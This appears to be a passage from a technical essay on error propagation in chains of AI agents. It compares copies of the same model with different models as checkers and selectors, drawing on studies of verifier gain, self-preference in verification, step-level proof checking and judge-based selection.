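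For each task, we would then average the final drifts of the A chain and the B chain. If biases add up, the alternating chain should drift by about that average, and the same is roughly true if both models pull equally hard towards different defaults. A larger drift would suggest that handoffs between unlike models cause additional errors. We would compare the alternating chain's typical error with the average for the two single-model chains to measure the effect of diversity, and with the better of the two to see whether mixing is worth doing.

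Two more comparisons would help interpret the results. One alternates two prompts while A runs every layer. If that reduces the error as much as adding B does, a second model is unnecessary. The other pairs A with a clearly weaker model to check whether the benefit disappears at about the predicted ratio of 1.2.

The test needs many tasks because the expected difference is small. With the correlations from the first Fermi analysis, it has to distinguish a typical error of 9.4σ from one of 8.5σ. If both kinds of chain run on the same tasks and their drifts are roughly normally distributed, about 165 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If each kind runs on separate tasks, the test needs nearly 800 tasks per kind (both task counts are calculated).

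## Using a different model to check rather than to pass on

A layer that restates an instruction adds its own error to the text, but a checker does not, because it only compares another agent's output with a standard, such as the manager's request, and then accepts or rejects it. The checker's mistakes matter when it lets bad work through or delays good work.

A second model that restates the task helps only if its errors offset those of the first, whereas a checker just has to detect the problem. If the checker can read the manager's request, it can detect that the contracts line is missing and send the plan back. It can therefore stop one-sided damage, which mixing models along the chain can't.

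A checker is much less useful if it misses the same errors the layer makes. In the earlier example of a chain with a checker at each layer, an independent checker removes four fifths of a layer's errors, but one with a correlation of 0.5 removes only a fifth.

### Why a copy overlooks a shared bias

The same problem affects signed errors. Suppose a checker uses the manager's request to estimate how forceful the plan should be, then compares the plan with that estimate. If the planner's error is e₁ and the checker's is e₂, the gap between the plan and the estimate is e₁ − e₂. If both errors have a typical size of σ and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the gap is 2σ²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1 the gap is always zero, so the checker approves every plan, however large the error.

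The table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the checker rejects any plan more than σ away from its own reading. The first two correlations come from the Fermi problems.

| Checker | ρ | Rejects a plan that is 2σ too forceful | Rejects a plan that is exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the planner | 0.87 | 7% | 4% |
| Different model | 0.55 | 46% | 23% |
| Model with unrelated errors | 0 | 84% | 32% |

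In a ten-layer restating chain with the same correlations, a second model lowered the typical error by only about 10%. Using the second model as the checker makes the checker more than six times as likely to catch a large error. It also causes more false alarms, because the checker now objects when its own reading is wrong too.

This calculation covers checks that depend on judgement. Looking for the number 90 in a plan requires little interpretation, so a copy could probably do that well.

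### Checking within and across model families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters which model checks an answer. The study used 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku, general knowledge and science. Each checker read a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and judged whether the answer was correct. The main comparisons used the 21 models that had been trained further after pretraining, which came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families.

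The main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers 60% of problems correctly and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers. If the checker also accepts 80% of the incorrect ones, 63% of the accepted answers are correct, a gain of 3 points. If it accepts only 50% of the incorrect ones, the gain is 13 points.

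Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from having another model in the same family check them, and most from having a model in a different family do so. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

Lu and colleagues measured similarity directly by comparing the written solutions of 12 models. The more two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. This held both within and between families, so family membership doesn't fully explain the pattern. The family labels are also imprecise, because the "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own larger model.

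Two other factors may contribute to the pattern. First, a strong model checking other families is often checking much weaker models, whose errors may be easier to spot, while a model checking itself is always checking one of equal strength. Second, some models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a model has already caught the errors it can, a further check by the same model may add little.

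Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions that depend on knowledge, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. All the problems had an answer key or fixed rules, so the results don't directly cover instructions with several reasonable readings, but the distinction probably applies to them too. Checking that a plan keeps to the 90-day limit is like checking a completed Sudoku, while deciding whether a cut is "significant" takes the same judgement as writing the plan.

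### Do models favour their own errors?

A checker that accepts many of its own errors may favour its own answers, or it may accept almost any answer. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these possibilities in *Verification Mirage*, using questions about medical images. Six open-weight models answered questions from five data sets, and each model then judged every wrong answer from all six without knowing which model had written it. This gave 122,364 judgements, and every acceptance was a mistake.

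The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for how lenient each checker was, how convincing each model's errors were, and differences between questions. After this adjustment, all six checkers were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. The odds ratio compares the odds of accepting each kind of error, where odds are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting.

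| Checker | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06–2.62 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11–2.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81–3.58 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63–5.25 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68–6.19 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37–9.87 |

If a checker has a 60% chance of accepting another model's error, its chance of accepting an equally convincing error of its own is 78% with an odds ratio of 2.32 and 93% with an odds ratio of 8.53.

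One rival explanation is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers whether or not those answers are correct. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, a checker's preference for its own answers was 7.09 percentage points stronger when the answers were wrong (95% interval 2.21 to 11.97). They conclude that self-preference can't fully explain the effect.

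That holds on average but not for every model. The difference was 26 points for Gemma and close to zero for Qwen3-VL and MedGemma, while Phi-4 preferred its correct answers more strongly than its wrong ones. MedGemma had the largest odds ratio in the main experiment, but in this test it favoured its right answers by 14 points and its wrong ones by 13.

A model may favour its own answers, right or wrong, without recognising its own style, because if it checks an answer by working the question out again, it will accept whatever matches its new answer. A fresh context doesn't make a copy of the model an independent checker. When the researchers had models answer again without seeing their first, wrong answer, only 8% of 1,503 new answers were correct, and 76% repeated the old error or were compatible with it.

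A better procedure can help even with the same model. MirageCheck has the model answer again and turns any disagreement into a specific question about the image. The model then looks at the image without seeing either answer, and afterward decides which answer the observation supports. On one data set, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 40%.

For an instruction, the equivalent would be to ask "What happens to a contract from 2019 under this plan?" rather than "Is this plan faithful?", then look for the answer in the manager's request. This experiment didn't test that, and a vague request usually settles a question less clearly than a medical image does. If the request doesn't define "contracts", for example, rereading it won't show which files count.

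### A strong copy or a weaker stranger

A different model helps less if it is bad at checking. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 29 models check solutions to recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 200 solutions. Human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, and the 29 models then tried to do the same.

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
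|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% |

Weak checkers passed nearly everything. Replacing a GPT-5 checker with Llama-3.3-70B would add diversity but lose most of the protection.

Together, the two studies suggest a rough trade-off between using a stronger checker and using a different model. GPT-5 missed 21% of wrong steps and Claude Sonnet 4 missed 56%. When checking its own errors, a model with GPT-5's miss rate would lose its advantage over one with Claude Sonnet 4's only if its odds of accepting those errors were about 4.8 times higher (calculated). The ratio was larger than that for two of the six image models and smaller for the other four. Those models were much smaller and did a different task, so the comparison only shows that a checker's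 leniency toward its own errors could matter more or less than its strength.

The results for self-checking were mixed. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in GPT-5's or Claude Sonnet 4's, as we'd expect if models overlook their own mistakes. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. All three models, including Claude itself, found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. Unlike Jin and colleagues, Pandit and colleagues don't adjust for how hard each model's errors are to catch.

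Several copies of gpt-oss-20B were also tested as checkers. Each marked the steps with little reasoning, and taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 attempts barely improved the result. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100.

The models graded a larger share of steps correctly than they got right when writing the solutions. This suggests that a checker can sometimes be less capable than the agent it checks. But a proof has strict rules, and the experts had official solutions for reference. An agent checking a restated instruction has neither, unless the manager gave a definite condition such as "less than 90 days".

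### Choosing between alternatives

A checker can also choose between several versions instead of judging one. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that a diverse team helps only if whoever chooses between its answers is good enough. Let M be the average quality of the team's answers, O the average quality of the best answer on each task, and B the average quality of answers from the best single model. Selector quality s is 0 for a random choice and 1 for always picking the best. The chosen answer then has an expected quality of M + s(O − M), which is higher than B when

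s > (B − M)/(O − M)

For example, if B is 80, M is 74 and O is 86, the threshold is 6/12, or 0.5. With a selector below that level, the diverse team performs worse than the best model alone.

The experiment used 42 tasks in areas such as coding, policy analysis and creative writing. In each team, three agents answered the task, and then either three judges selected one answer or the researchers blended all three. Judges compared the result with a single answer from Claude Opus, and a win rate of 0.5 means the team's result was no better than that answer. The win rates in the first column come from the same three judges who selected the answers, so Maryanskyy and colleagues repeated the comparison with independent judges.

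| Team | Method | Win rate | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Separate judges select | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Three copies of Opus | Separate judges select | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The agents vote | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Another model blends the answers | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The diverse team did well only when independent judges chose between its answers. The agents' vote may have failed because each agent preferred its own answer, which would produce a three-way tie that the software broke at random. The judges rated every comparison between answers from the copies of Opus as a tie, so they had no basis for choosing one.

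Part of the gain may not come from diversity. The baseline was always Opus, so if the judges generally preferred GPT-5.4's answers, choosing GPT-5.4 every time would also have beaten it. The researchers acknowledge that a comparison with the strongest single model might give different results. They also didn't measure s directly. They estimated the threshold at about 0.57 from an eight-task pilot, and the main results are only broadly consistent with that estimate.

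Each layer in a restating chain receives one version of a plan and passes on one version, so no layer can choose an excellent plan over a weaker one. In this model of the chain, mixing different AI models without a selector gives the average of their quality, which is worse than using the best AI model throughout. This model of the chain leaves out signed errors, which can partly cancel without anyone choosing between versions.

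To benefit from selection, the manager could have two different models write a plan from the original request and a third compare the plans with that request. This adds at least two model calls at each layer where it is used, so it makes most sense at the first layer, where a misreading affects every agent below. The third model has to choose the plan closest to what the manager meant, even if the other reads better. The judges in this experiment compared finished work rather than instructions, so their results don't measure how well models would make that choice.

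### False alarms and retries

Stricter checking usually rejects more good work. On the data set where MirageCheck cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 40%, it also raised the share of right answers rejected from 15% to 31%. If a four-layer chain had a checker with these rates at every layer, and false alarms were independent, a chain with sound work at every layer would pass without a false alarm 53% of the time with the ordinary check but only 22% with the stricter one (calculated).

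A different model can wrongly reject more correct work than a copy of the model that produced it. As a checker in Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected about 7% of its own correct steps but 15% of GPT-5's. A copy may accept an unusual but valid step because it would have written the same one.

A rejection also has to lead to a better attempt. If the planner tries again with the same request and no new information, it has the same task-specific bias. Jin and colleagues tested a loop in which a model checked its own answer and used the verdict to revise it. After five rounds of ordinary checking, average accuracy had fallen from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck it was 41.3%, so better checking prevented the decline but produced almost no improvement.

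Returning the plan with a specific objection, such as "the contracts exception is missing", should work better than a bare rejection because it shows the planner what to correct. If two models disagree about a vague word, a retry may only replace one reasonable reading with another.

### What the checker gets to read

A checker that sees only the distorted instruction can miss the error in it. Suppose the planner drops the contracts line from the manager's request, and the coordinator turns the plan into an order. A checker that compares the order with the plan will find nothing wrong, whichever model it runs on. It can find the missing line only if it can read the manager's request. For the same reason, planted errors survived in chains of agents that copied faithfully.

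Giving a checker access to the original request can matter more than adding checkers. Suppose each of four layers would lose an intact condition on 10% of tasks, and a checker misses 20% of losses, all independently. If every layer has a checker that sees only the text that layer received, 7.8% of chains lose the condition undetected. If a single checker at the end compares the final order with the manager's request, 6.9% do. If each check also has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the four local checks interrupt 34% of the chains that kept the condition, and the final check interrupts 10%.

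The final check has to happen before the worker deletes anything, and a problem found that late may mean redoing the whole chain. The check can also miss a misreading that the checker shares with the planner. If they are copies of the same model and both take "contracts" to mean signed PDFs, the checker can read the manager's exact words and still approve an order that deletes unsigned drafts. A different model is more likely to flag the mistake. But if the two models disagree about whether drafts count as contracts, they can't settle it from the text, and the agents should ask the manager.
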